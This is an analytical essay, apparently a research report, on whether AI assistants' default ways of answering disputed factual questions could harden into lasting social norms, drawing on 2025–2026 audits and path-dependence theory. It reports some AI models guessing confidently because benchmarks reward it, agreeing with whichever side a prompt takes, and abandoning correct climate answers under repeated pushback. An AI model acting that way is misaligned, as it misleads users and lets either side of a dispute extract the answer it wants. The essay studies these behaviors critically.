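# How the Default Behaviors of AI Assistants Could Become Lasting Norms for Settling Factual Disputes

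## What a default is and when it becomes a norm

People ask AI assistants like OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude many factual questions on which there is real disagreement, such as whether a supplement works, how many people died in a war, or how a minimum wage affected employment. An assistant can give a verdict or withhold one, name its sources or leave them out, and rely on a health ministry or consult the research itself. Its default is whatever it does when the user doesn't specify. It is still uncertain whether these early defaults will become the way societies settle factual disputes and remain in place even after something better comes along.

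An *assistant default* is what an AI assistant does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for anything else. A *dispute-settling norm* is a shared expectation about what counts as proof, who must supply it and when a factual question is considered closed. Much has to happen before a default, which is only a behavior of software, becomes an expectation that people share.

### Where defaults come from

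Developers write down only some of an assistant's defaults, and the rest come from training. A developer first trains a large language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of human writing, and the model picks up that writing's ways of arguing, qualifying and citing along with its facts. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its model should behave, gives the role of human text in training as a reason to expect the model to reason with human concepts. The developer then fine-tunes the model in a second, smaller round of training, in which people compare answers and the developer adjusts the model toward the kind they prefer. If the raters like a balanced tone, the model will tend to adopt one, even on questions where the evidence is lopsided.

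Developers also write rules and train models on them. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss how Anthropic uses its constitution during fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates fixed rules from defaults that users and developers can override. Some defaults are easier to change than others. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), tone and style may shift with hints in the conversation, while truthfulness and objectivity should change only on explicit instruction. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) lists the defaults of an earlier version of the spec, with "Express uncertainty" in the looser group and "Assume an objective point of view" in the firmer one. Under that scheme, hints in a conversation can change how much an assistant hedges, but only an explicit instruction should change its objectivity.

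A business that builds a product on a model can add a system message, a set of instructions that the user normally does not see. A pharmacy chain could tell its assistant to send every medical question to a pharmacist. Strictly speaking, that would be the chain's choice rather than a default, but the user could not easily tell the difference. Many assistants also search the web and compose an answer from the pages they find, so their default behavior includes choosing among sources. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a Google paper by Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), calls the way current models weigh conflicting retrieved sources largely opaque.

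An assistant's behavior can differ from its written rules. According to OpenAI, training lags behind the rules, sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, cannot cover every situation, and may generalize in ways nobody intended. So the way to find out an assistant's default is to ask it questions and look at the answers.

### One question, four answers

In *Alcohol Use and Cardiovascular Disease*, a review for the American Heart Association, Piano, Marcus and colleagues (2025) considered whether moderate drinking protects the heart. For one or two drinks a day, they found anything from no added risk to a possible reduction in risk for coronary artery disease, stroke and sudden death. Three or more drinks a day were associated with worse outcomes in every cardiovascular disease they examined. They concluded that nobody yet knows whether drinking is part of a healthy lifestyle.

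If someone asks whether a glass of wine a day is good for the heart, an assistant could reply, "No, that's a myth." The reply gives no evidence, but a reader learns from it that the question has an answer and that asking the assistant is how to get it. The reader would learn the same from a flat "yes", and both answers are more certain than the evidence just described supports. A flat answer is fine if it is well *calibrated*, meaning that how confident it sounds matches how often such answers are right. "Heavy drinking harms the heart" is flat and well calibrated, and an assistant that heavily qualified it would mislead people.

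A *hedge* is wording that signals uncertainty or declines to give a verdict. Harvard Health Publishing's *Alcohol and heart health* has a good example: "the cardiovascular effects of light to moderate drinking remain uncertain." It follows a plain statement that heavy use is harmful, so the reader can see where the doubt begins, but not yet what would resolve it. *Top Things to Know* (Piano and Marcus, 2025) hedges more usefully, calling the evidence mixed because some observational studies suggest a benefit while genetic studies have found no clear one. A hedge like "experts disagree, so talk to your doctor" would be worse because it could follow almost any medical question and would tell the reader little about alcohol and the heart.

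Hedging may do harm outside the conversation. The American Heart Association's *Letter and response on AHA Alcohol CVD Statement* cites a survey of 498 cardiology patients, 66.3% of whom had come across reports that moderate drinking can be good for the heart. Patients exposed to such reports, or to mixed messages, had higher odds of hazardous drinking (odds ratio 1.67, 95% confidence interval 1.02 to 2.74). This is weak evidence against hedging, because the odds ratio combines mixed messages with favorable ones, and people who drink a lot may be better at remembering good news about alcohol.

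The third kind of answer relies on a health agency: "The World Health Organization says no amount of alcohol is safe, so no." This is *source deference*, treating a claim as settled because a certain kind of source says so. An answer can instead cite a source to show readers where to check the claim, which they may then find unconvincing. A reader who gets many answers that defer to sources learns to settle a factual question by finding the body in charge of it.

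Several bodies issue guidance on alcohol, and they don't agree. Piano and colleagues quote the World Health Organization's statement that "no level of alcohol consumption is safe for health," and note that the US dietary guidelines for 2020 to 2025 avoided any definite claim about low-level drinking. The New York Times' *American Heart Association revives theory that light drinking may be good for you* (2025) pointed out that the Association's review clashes with Centers for Disease Control and Prevention guidance and seems to depart from the Association's own 2023 statement. An assistant that defers to official guidance will therefore give different answers depending on the agency and the year. It may also answer a different question from the one the user asked, which was about the heart, since the World Health Organization's statement is about health in general.

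Finally, an assistant could set out the studies. Piano and colleagues report an analysis that sorted them by design:

- In 27 case-control studies, which compare people who have coronary artery disease with people who do not, drinking up to about three drinks a day went with a 13% lower risk on average.
- In 95 cohort studies, which follow drinkers and nondrinkers over time, the reduction was 5%.
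- Genetic studies, which use inherited variants linked to drinking as a stand-in for drinking itself, showed no significant association.

The study designs have different weaknesses. Nondrinkers in an observational study may include people who have given up alcohol, so the choice of comparison group can change the result. In genetic studies, a gene may affect the heart by some route other than alcohol, and there are often too few participants to detect a benefit that appears only at low doses. The pattern of drinking also matters. Compared with lifelong abstainers, moderate drinkers with no heavy sessions had a relative risk of 0.64, while those with occasional heavy sessions had a relative risk of 1.12, with an interval that included no difference. A reader who gets this far learns some of the reasons for the dispute and that randomized trials of moderate drinking could do much to settle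 it, but the answer is long and many people will not finish it.

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, comes close to ranking the studies first among the four. Hila argues that people gain knowledge only by grasping the reasons for a claim, not by relying on a source that is usually right, and fears that reliable AI answers will leave people with less incentive to look for those reasons. That standard seems too strict for a busy person with one question about wine. Marchal and colleagues observe that nobody can master every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony of others. This dependence goes better when people can keep track of whom they are depending on, which psychologists call source monitoring. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) describes how source monitoring lets people trace a claim to someone accountable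 and discount bad testimony. The agency answer lets a reader do this, but the flat verdict leaves the assistant as the only source to remember.

### Habit, convention, norm

Even if an assistant gives one of these kinds of answer for years and its users get used to it, that alone does not make it a norm. Bicchieri (2006) uses the example of brushing one's teeth. Nearly everyone does it in the morning, but each person would go on doing it if the neighbors stopped, so it is a habit rather than a norm. The same is true when a million people each check facts with an assistant because it is quick.

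In a convention, what each person does depends on what the others do. The philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, treated conventions as arbitrary, self-perpetuating solutions to recurring coordination problems. Driving on the right is the usual case. On his definition a regularity is a convention in a population when five things are true and everyone knows that they are, and knows that everyone else knows:

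1. Everyone conforms.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers general conformity, provided that at least all but one conform.
5. There is an incompatible alternative that everyone would prefer to follow on the same terms.

A choice can be arbitrary in this sense even when one option is better. Suppose two colleagues must agree on one sentence about alcohol for a leaflet. Each can accept the assistant's answer or consult the studies, which would give them a better sentence. But if one relies on the assistant and the other on the studies, they cannot agree and end up with no sentence.

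| | B accepts the assistant | B goes to the studies |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts the assistant** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to the studies** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching choices are stable. If the pair already relies on the assistant, whoever switches alone gets 0 instead of 1, so neither has a reason to switch first, even though both would get 2 if they switched together.

A social norm adds the thought that one ought to comply. Bicchieri defines it for situations in which people's interests partly conflict, as they do in arguments, where each side would like to win without proving anything but both are better off if everyone has to bring evidence. She counts a rule as a social norm when enough people know that it applies and prefer to follow it if they hold two beliefs. The first, an *empirical expectation*, is that enough others follow the rule. The second, a *normative expectation*,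 is that enough others expect them to follow it and may be ready to punish those who don't. An employee who would repeat the assistant's answer whatever her colleagues thought has a habit. In an office with such a norm, an employee who has read the alcohol trials would still feel obliged to repeat the answer because her colleagues would otherwise think her careless.

Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms, because people who expect and want conformity will reproach those who deviate. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that conventions need not become norms, since people could keep following one without ever treating it as a duty.

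This makes norms hard to observe. The number of people who consult an assistant is weak evidence of what they think others expect of them, and people badly misjudge those expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a survey in which all the landlords interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would. Such mistakes can sustain a norm that most people privately oppose, because each believes that the rest approve.

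### Good practices, entrenched practices and the four links

A norm may last because people compare it with the alternatives and judge it better. It may also last through *entrenchment*, which is the persistence of a practice because changing it is difficult or goes unconsidered, even where a better one is available. Theories of path dependence address how far early accidents decide which practice becomes established. Age alone cannot separate a good practice from an entrenched one, because both will be old. A clearer test is whether people switch when a better option appears. They often don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Bicchieri's point that inefficiency is not enough to end a norm, with corruption as the example. It also notes that some settled patterns collapse suddenly, as smoking in public without asking did.

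Entrenchment can protect good practices as well as bad ones. If readers and editors came to insist on citations, a developer who wanted to drop them to save money would meet resistance. The same inertia could keep assistants hedging about the health effects of moderate drinking long after a large trial had answered the question.

For a default to become an entrenched norm, four links would have to hold.

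1. **The default persists across models.** Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* raises the possibility that current behaviors pass to future models by default. Developers can also intervene: OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a revision of August 2026 that clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.
2. **Users come to expect it.** They would have to expect it of one another as well as of the software, so that a person who settles a question some other way has explaining to do.
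3. **Institutions build on it.** A newspaper's checking routine or a hospital's leaflets would rely on answers of that kind, and changing the default would then mean changing the routine too.
4. **It survives a better alternative.** Without this link the practice may be lasting on its merits.

The four links are not independent. A developer may keep a default because institutions rely on it, so multiplying four separate probabilities could make the outcome look less likely than it is. Each body of evidence, from audits of answers to the history of Wikipedia, has to be checked against all four links, though most of it will be relevant to only one or two. For instance, an audit of a single model can establish what the default is today, but it can't establish any of the links.

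## How assistants answer disputed questions of fact today

Audits from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI assistants answer disputed questions of fact by default, seldom declining and usually sounding sure. But leading models often reach different verdicts on the same claim, and they draw on different kinds of websites. If a norm is forming around them, it is more likely to be an expectation that a confident answer is always available than a shared idea of what counts as proof.

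### Answering when unsure

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, runs a monthly test of how ten leading chatbots handle false claims in the news. The share of prompts that the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025, according to the newsletter Popular Information. Over the same year, the share of answers that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35% (NewsGuard, 2025).

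NewsGuard put the second figure in its headline, but some answers also improved. If the chatbots corrected the claim whenever they neither repeated it nor declined, corrections rose from 51% to 65%. Users got a mix of right and wrong answers instead of refusals, with slightly more wrong ones. Error rates varied widely. The Decoder reports 10% for Claude, 40% for ChatGPT and 57% for the model from Inflection, a smaller developer. These percentages are consistent with about 30 prompts per chatbot, so small gaps between chatbots mean little, but all ten had stopped declining.

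*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models guess because of how they are tested. Most of the influential benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a developer who wants a high score does better with a model that always guesses. An answer that is 30% likely to be right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none.

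| Points for a wrong answer | Expected score if the model guesses | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 | 0 |
| −3 | 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 | 0 |

If a test deducts *c* points for an error, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With no penalty, any guess is worth making. With a one-point penalty, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and with a three-point penalty, only when it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues propose that test designers state such a threshold in the instructions and set the penalty to match.

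Whether chatbots seem to be improving can depend on the penalty for repeating falsehoods. Over the year, the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested rose from 51 points per hundred prompts to 65 with no penalty, but fell from 33 to 30 when they lost a point each time they repeated a falsehood. This evidence does not establish that benchmark scoring caused the refusals to disappear. Developers may instead have become more willing to let chatbots answer once the chatbots could search the web.

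For its AI Trust Benchmark, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. For the project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), staff scored repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Some questions were simple lookups, and others were on contested subjects like voter ID and asylum support. The criteria included whether an answer communicated uncertainty and whether it stayed materially the same from day to day.

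The results were better than the title suggests. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive civic questions. The recurring fault was that models left out qualifications, presenting outdated figures as current or describing a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as though it applied in all four nations. These answers needed a specific hedge such as "as of last year" or "in England", and a phrase like "experts disagree" would not have fixed them. A user who asked only once would have had no sign that the hedge was missing. In a handful of cases a model was clearly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

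In a larger test, the Open Data Institute, a British research organization, put more than 22,000 queries about public services to several models and compared the answers with the government's website. These models, too, rarely responded that they did not know, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

### Which sites assistants cite

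A citation helps settle a dispute only if the cited page is trustworthy and supports the claim. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, had journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judge more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* reported that about 45% of the answers had errors. Popular Information reported serious sourcing problems in 31% of all answers and 72% of Gemini's. That measure counts both missing and wrong attributions, so it does not show how often a cited page failed to support the claim. The gap between Gemini and the others suggests that good sourcing was not a default shared across assistants in 2025.

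In *Introducing NewsBench*, Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, reports giving 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and examining the kinds of sites cited in their 12,542 answers. AI judges scored the answers after Forum AI had adjusted the judges until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. About 15% of the answers cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet. On foreign policy, the share was 35% overall, 51% for ChatGPT and 44% for Grok. More than 45% of all answers cited a commercial source, such as a retailer or an investment bank.

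Some of these citations are hard to defend. Claude cited *Global Times*, a Chinese state tabloid, on the United States' form of government. Claude and Grok both cited Ammo.com, an ammunition seller, on liberals' views of gun regulation, while stronger answers used pollsters like Pew and Gallup.

Good sources did not guarantee good answers either. Claude had the best average source quality of the four, yet 41% of its answers contained at least one factual error, against 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini and 43% for Grok. A reader who chose an assistant by the quality of its citations would have passed over the most accurate one. (The judges' own disagreement with the experts, at 14%, is larger than ChatGPT's whole error rate, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

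Checking a citation can expose an assistant's error, but not when the cited source contains the same error. In one answer that Forum AI examined, Claude credited two quotations to Raul Grijalva, a congressman who had already died. NPR had named Adelita Grijalva as the speaker, so anyone who opened its story would have seen the mistake. In a separate trial by Full Fact, a Gemini model wrongly claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and it linked to fake news articles that supported the claim.

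Forum AI found that 90% of answers about elections were flawed, meaning that they had a factual error, a partisan lean or a poor choice of source. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% had a factual error. More than half of the election answers therefore failed only on lean or sourcing, and those judgments depend much more on what Forum AI's experts consider neutral and well sourced.

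### Whose verdicts assistants adopt

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, rates political claims on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek could predict PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims. It scored the models using macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each rating, this measure combines how often the model was right when it chose that rating with the share of claims with that rating that it correctly identified. It then averages the results for the six ratings, so rare ratings count as much as common ones.

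Without outside help, the models scored between roughly 0.1 and 0.3. Reasoning at length before answering added only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's had trouble finding anything useful. Giving the models summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles improved scores far more than choosing a stronger model did. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the best setup reached 0.90 with the summaries, up from 0.27 without them.

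But the evidence was PolitiFact's own work and the task was to predict PolitiFact's ratings, so a model given the right article mostly just had to repeat the article's conclusion. The experiment is good evidence that models will adopt a fact-checker's verdict when they have one, but much weaker evidence that they could weigh a body of studies that no fact-checker has summarized, such as the research on moderate drinking.

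Full Fact's trial shows the same behavior in ordinary use. Starting in February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT shortly before publishing their article and again afterward. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so there is no error rate to compare with other audits.

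Many of the answers improved once Full Fact had published an article that the models could find. Three models had said a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window was real, and all three corrected themselves after publication. But two Gemini models still treated an AI-generated picture of Earth as a genuine photograph from the Artemis II mission even after publication. Before publication, models could also give different wrong answers about the same scene. Grok described a traffic jam in Armenia as people leaving Crimea because of fuel shortages, while Gemini 2.5 Pro placed it at the Burning Man festival in Nevada. Both identified the scene without reliable evidence, though a list of errors doesn't show how often models said they didn't know.

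Foreign propaganda is a harder test of deference because a state can publish many pages in support of a false claim. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes queries that the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard built from false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. NPR found that the popular chatbots mostly pushed back and were less likely than search engines to pass falsehoods on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots but still pushed back more often than not. These results are more encouraging than those of NewsGuard's 2025 audit, but the two tests used different claims, so comparing them cannot show how much chatbots improved. The summaries' weaker results matter because so many people see them. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports that Google counts 2.5 billion monthly users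 of its version.

Assistants seem to favor established news outlets and fact-checkers when a search turns them up. In a study by DeVerna and colleagues, models with web search cited PolitiFact most, followed by outlets like the Associated Press and CNN. NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of the sources as generally credible. Forum AI found far more dubious sourcing, but its prompts included many subjects that no fact-checker had covered, which may explain much of the difference.

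These audits are hard to use as a measure of source deference because the answer key usually comes from the kind of authority to which a model might defer, such as PolitiFact, Full Fact, NewsGuard or the British government's website. Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes a benchmark that a government-sponsored institute in Estonia built to test resistance to Russia's "strategic narratives". A model that always accepted such an authority's word would do very well on that authority's test. This is mostly harmless for claims that are provably false. But if developers train models to do well on such tests, they may strengthen source deference on open questions too, much as benchmarks that don't penalize wrong answers encourage guessing.

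### How often models agree

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026), a study by the fact-checking company Lenz, compared five models without an answer key. Each model had web search and was given 1,000 recent claims that users had submitted to Lenz's platform. The models rated each claim "True", "Mostly True", "Mixed", "Mostly False" or "False", and gave their confidence from 1 to 10. After exclusions, 997 claims remained.

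All five models agreed on 37% of the claims. On the other 63%, at least one model dissented from the majority or there was no majority. Many of these disagreements were small, such as "True" against "Mostly True", but on 23% of all claims the furthest-apart verdicts differed by two steps or more. On 34 claims, about 3%, one model chose "True" and another "False". Health had the most disagreement of the eight subjects, with a gap of two steps or more on 30% of claims, against 13% in history. (A May 2026 version by Jordanov (2026) found a split on 67% of claims, but it used a four-label scale and a different set of models, so the fall to 63% is not a trend.)

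The models also differed in how often they gave a flat verdict. The middle column below shows each model's combined share of "True" and "False" verdicts.

| Model | Flat verdicts | Average confidence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with search | 83% | 9.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | 77% | 9.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 64% | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 55% | 9.2 |
| Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research | 43% | 9.1 |

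All five models judged the same claims, so the claims cannot explain the range from 43% to 83%. The models were all highly confident, rating their confidence at 9 or 10 for 76% of their answers. The model with the fewest flat verdicts was about as confident as the rest, so a model that qualifies a verdict evidently doesn't necessarily doubt it.

Taken together, the five models' confidence ratings still indicated how far their verdicts would differ. Verdicts were two or more steps apart on only 3% of claims where every model gave a 9 or 10, compared with 54% where at least one model gave 6 or less. Someone who consults a single assistant sees only one of the five ratings, and the models use the scale differently, so an 8 from one may mean the same as a 9 from another.

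These figures probably overstate how much the models' judgments differ. Each model judged each claim only once, so some of the disagreement may come from variation between runs of the same model. People who label claims professionally also disagree with one another, and the study can't show which model was right. It also didn't let models abstain, although in early trials some had refused to judge certain claims while others would judge any claim. Always answering may therefore be less widespread than NewsGuard's figures imply.

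An assistant's answer can also depend on how the user words the question. Forum AI gave the chatbots one prompt stating that voter ID laws protect democracy and another stating that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with whichever statement it received. Grok took the right-wing position both times, while Claude and Gemini engaged with each statement without endorsing it.

Users can also argue an assistant out of a correct answer. UNESCO and University College London tested 15 models by getting accurate answers about climate change and then repeatedly objecting to them. Every model eventually accepted a false claim, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) adds that the models did not change every answer. An assistant that yields to persistence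 is still poorly suited to settling a dispute, because each side can keep objecting until it gets the answer it wants.

### Do the tests resemble what people use?

OpenAI and Google both objected to Full Fact's trial. Full Fact had accessed the models through an application programming interface (API), which software developers use, and OpenAI said this was not the typical ChatGPT experience. It also objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google tried them there.

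The objections have some force, because a consumer app can have its own instructions and search tools, and two of the three Gemini models came from an older generation. Full Fact replies that nobody outside the companies can tell which version an app uses, so it sampled several. The newest of the three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still accounted for or shared in seven of the 33 errors before publication. Google's retest is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it took place after Full Fact had contacted the company, when many of the fact checks were probably online. The trial had already found that models often improve once fact checks are online, so people who asked while a rumor was spreading may have received worse answers.

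For the study of defaults, the objection applies even more strongly to Lenz. Jordanov and colleagues told each model to act as a fact-checker and pick one of five labels, so their results show how models judge claims when instructed to, not what they do by default. An election audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, comes closer to testing defaults. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), researchers put 400 prompts to each of six developers' default consumer models. Most of the prompts were ordinary questions that a voter might ask about when, where and how to vote.

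Even a test of the right product goes out of date quickly. Lenz replaced every model on its panel with a newer or different one between its May and July 2026 snapshots. A single audit can show that several assistants share a habit, as NewsGuard's did, but only repeated audits can show whether their successors share it. NewsGuard tracked only one habit, declining to answer, for a full year, and it did not last.

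## Arguments for and against early defaults lasting

Within about a year, chatbots stopped declining to answer, so at least one early default was easy to change. The argument that other defaults will last comes mostly from economics. Economists call a process *path-dependent* when its outcome depends on its early steps and not only on the merits of the options.

### How an early lead grows

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, W. Brian Arthur (1983) imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers have no preference for either side of the road. If one side gets ahead by chance, the remaining drivers join it. Arthur calls this increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more beneficial as more people choose it. The winning side may not be the better one, and nobody could have predicted it from the drivers' preferences. Once one side has won, small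 rewards would no longer persuade drivers to switch.

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) compared such processes to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats. Let each red ball stand for a person who settles questions by accepting an assistant's verdict, and each blue ball for one who asks to see the studies. If the first draw is red, two of the three balls are now red, and a second red draw makes it three of four. The chance of drawing three reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice the chance of three heads in a row with a fair coin. After 100 draws, every result from no reds to 100 reds is equally likely, but by then one more ball changes red's share by less than a percentage point.

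This urn usually settles on a mixture, in which some people keep accepting verdicts and others keep asking for studies. For one color to take over, the leading color has to be drawn more often than its share of the balls. For instance, if the odds of drawing each color were proportional to the square of its number of balls, a lead of two balls to one would give red a 4/5 chance instead of 2/3, and in the long run nearly every ball would be the same color.

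The color that takes over may also be the worse one. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, reproduces an example of Arthur's in which everyone has the same preferences and option B would eventually serve them all better:

| People who have already chosen the option | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff from A** | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| **Payoff from B** | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

Suppose people choose in turn between two options, A and B, which both become more valuable as more people choose them. Each person picks whichever is worth more at that moment. The first picks A because it is worth 10 and B is worth 4. That makes A slightly more valuable, so the next person picks it too, and nobody ever chooses B. After 90 people have chosen, A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if they had all chosen it. Accepting a verdict could be like A, useful from the first day, while asking for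 evidence may become useful only once enough people know how to read it.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, two economists critical of the theory, replied that real people would find a way out of lock-in. According to Puffert, they argued that the owner of B could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. AI developers own their products and can attract users this way. But nobody owns a norm, so a developer who spent money teaching the public to ask for evidence would share the benefit with every rival whose assistant could supply it. Foresight may not prevent lock-in either, since Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, found that expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse.

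### The typewriter keyboard

David's example was the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter by trial and error to stop its typebars from jamming, and Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rivals soon developed machines without typebars, as well as keyboards that David considered more sensible. Touch typing then appeared, and it was adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the keyboard that offices had. By about 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars were offering QWERTY too.

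David named three conditions behind this: the keyboard and the typist's training had to match, the whole system became cheaper to use as it spread, and typists could not easily unlearn what they knew. But manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists. Assistants may have the same imbalance, since a developer can retrain a model much faster than a newsroom can change how it checks facts. Fast retraining could therefore help a default survive, if developers use it to match what people already expect.

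Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. David had relied on a wartime US Navy experiment in which retraining typists on the Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days. In Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), Liebowitz and Margolis describe finding a copy of the study. The Navy compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, but for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, had reportedly run the experiment himself.

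By contrast, the results of a government test in the 1950s favored QWERTY over Dvorak. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak as they had on QWERTY. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who got extra training on QWERTY.

Kay (2011) defended David in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*. Three studies that Liebowitz and Margolis themselves cite found that Dvorak had an advantage of 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%, and in a market without friction even a slightly better keyboard should win. Liebowitz and Margolis hold that people have no reason to switch if the gain is smaller than the cost of switching. The same disagreement will arise over any default that seems to persist despite a better alternative, because an alternative can be better for new users and still not be worth the trouble for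 people with settled habits.

The QWERTY layout may not have been an accident. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, count how often typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would have used two neighboring typebars in a row. In about 145,000 words, this would have happened 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. They conclude that QWERTY was close to the best design for its first machine, and doubt that it should be the literature's model case of an inferior standard. If they are right, QWERTY is a better warning about defaults that start out sensible than about accidental ones. For example, sending users to a doctor is good advice from a model that often gets medicine wrong, but the habit could continue after models stop making those errors.

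### When a bad start corrects itself

Laboratory experiments provide evidence for both sides. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes the economists Hossain and Morgan, whose subjects chose between competing platforms and never got stuck on the worse one in 60 runs. Heggedal and Helland (2012) replicated this result, but it no longer held when they raised some payoffs, even though the better platform was still better.

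Experiments in which people see what others have answered are closer to factual disputes. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reanalyzed six sets of these experiments and found that in each, the better option recovered from a bad start. A wrong answer with 80% support keeps that support only if at least 80% of newcomers choose it, which rarely happens. In Solomon Asch's studies, people had to say which of three lines matched another. They gave the wrong answer 37% of the time when everyone before them had given it, but 9% of the time when one person had answered correctly.

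Some groups do get stuck on the worse answer, and *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. Suppose that when two answers are equally popular, 45% of people choose the worse one and 55% the better one, a gap of 10 percentage points. Suppose also that the share choosing the worse answer jumps by 20 points, from 35% to 55%, when that answer goes from just behind to just ahead. Its slim majority then grows. A group can always get stuck this way when the jump is bigger than the gap. In the experiments the paper reanalyzed, which included questions of fact, groups rarely got stuck otherwise.

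A flat verdict might encourage such jumps. If an assistant answers "yes" whether the evidence leans slightly or overwhelmingly that way, readers learn only which side the evidence favors. A hedge that gave the strength of the evidence would let them respond in proportion to it. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments were about other people's choices, not an assistant's answers.

Van de Rijt's optimistic result does not cover situations in which people punish dissenters or in which an option becomes more useful as others adopt it. Social norms often involve punishment, and institutions that build on assistants would make conformity more useful, so self-correction should be weaker once a habit has become a norm.

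### Four sources of inertia

In *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, Forethought applies this reasoning to AI. Developers write their model specs for the near future. OpenAI aims at most three months ahead, and Anthropic expects its constitution to change. Forethought's central premise is that later models will tend to inherit the behavior these specs describe anyway. If those models are far more capable and have much larger roles, they may be following rules that suited weaker ones, and people may no longer notice that anyone chose the rules. Few people would dispute that today's specs are provisional, so the argument depends on the claim that the behavior has inertia, and Forethought identifies four sources of it.

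*Direct transmission* between models can happen without anyone choosing it. Developers train new models partly on synthetic data, including older models' successful answers and written reasoning, and habits in that text may carry over along with the skills. New models also learn from what people write online about ChatGPT or Claude, and may start to behave as described. One objection is that developers select synthetic data for how well it solves problems, not for the habits it shows. In response, Forethought points to experiments in which models picked up traits that filters should have removed.

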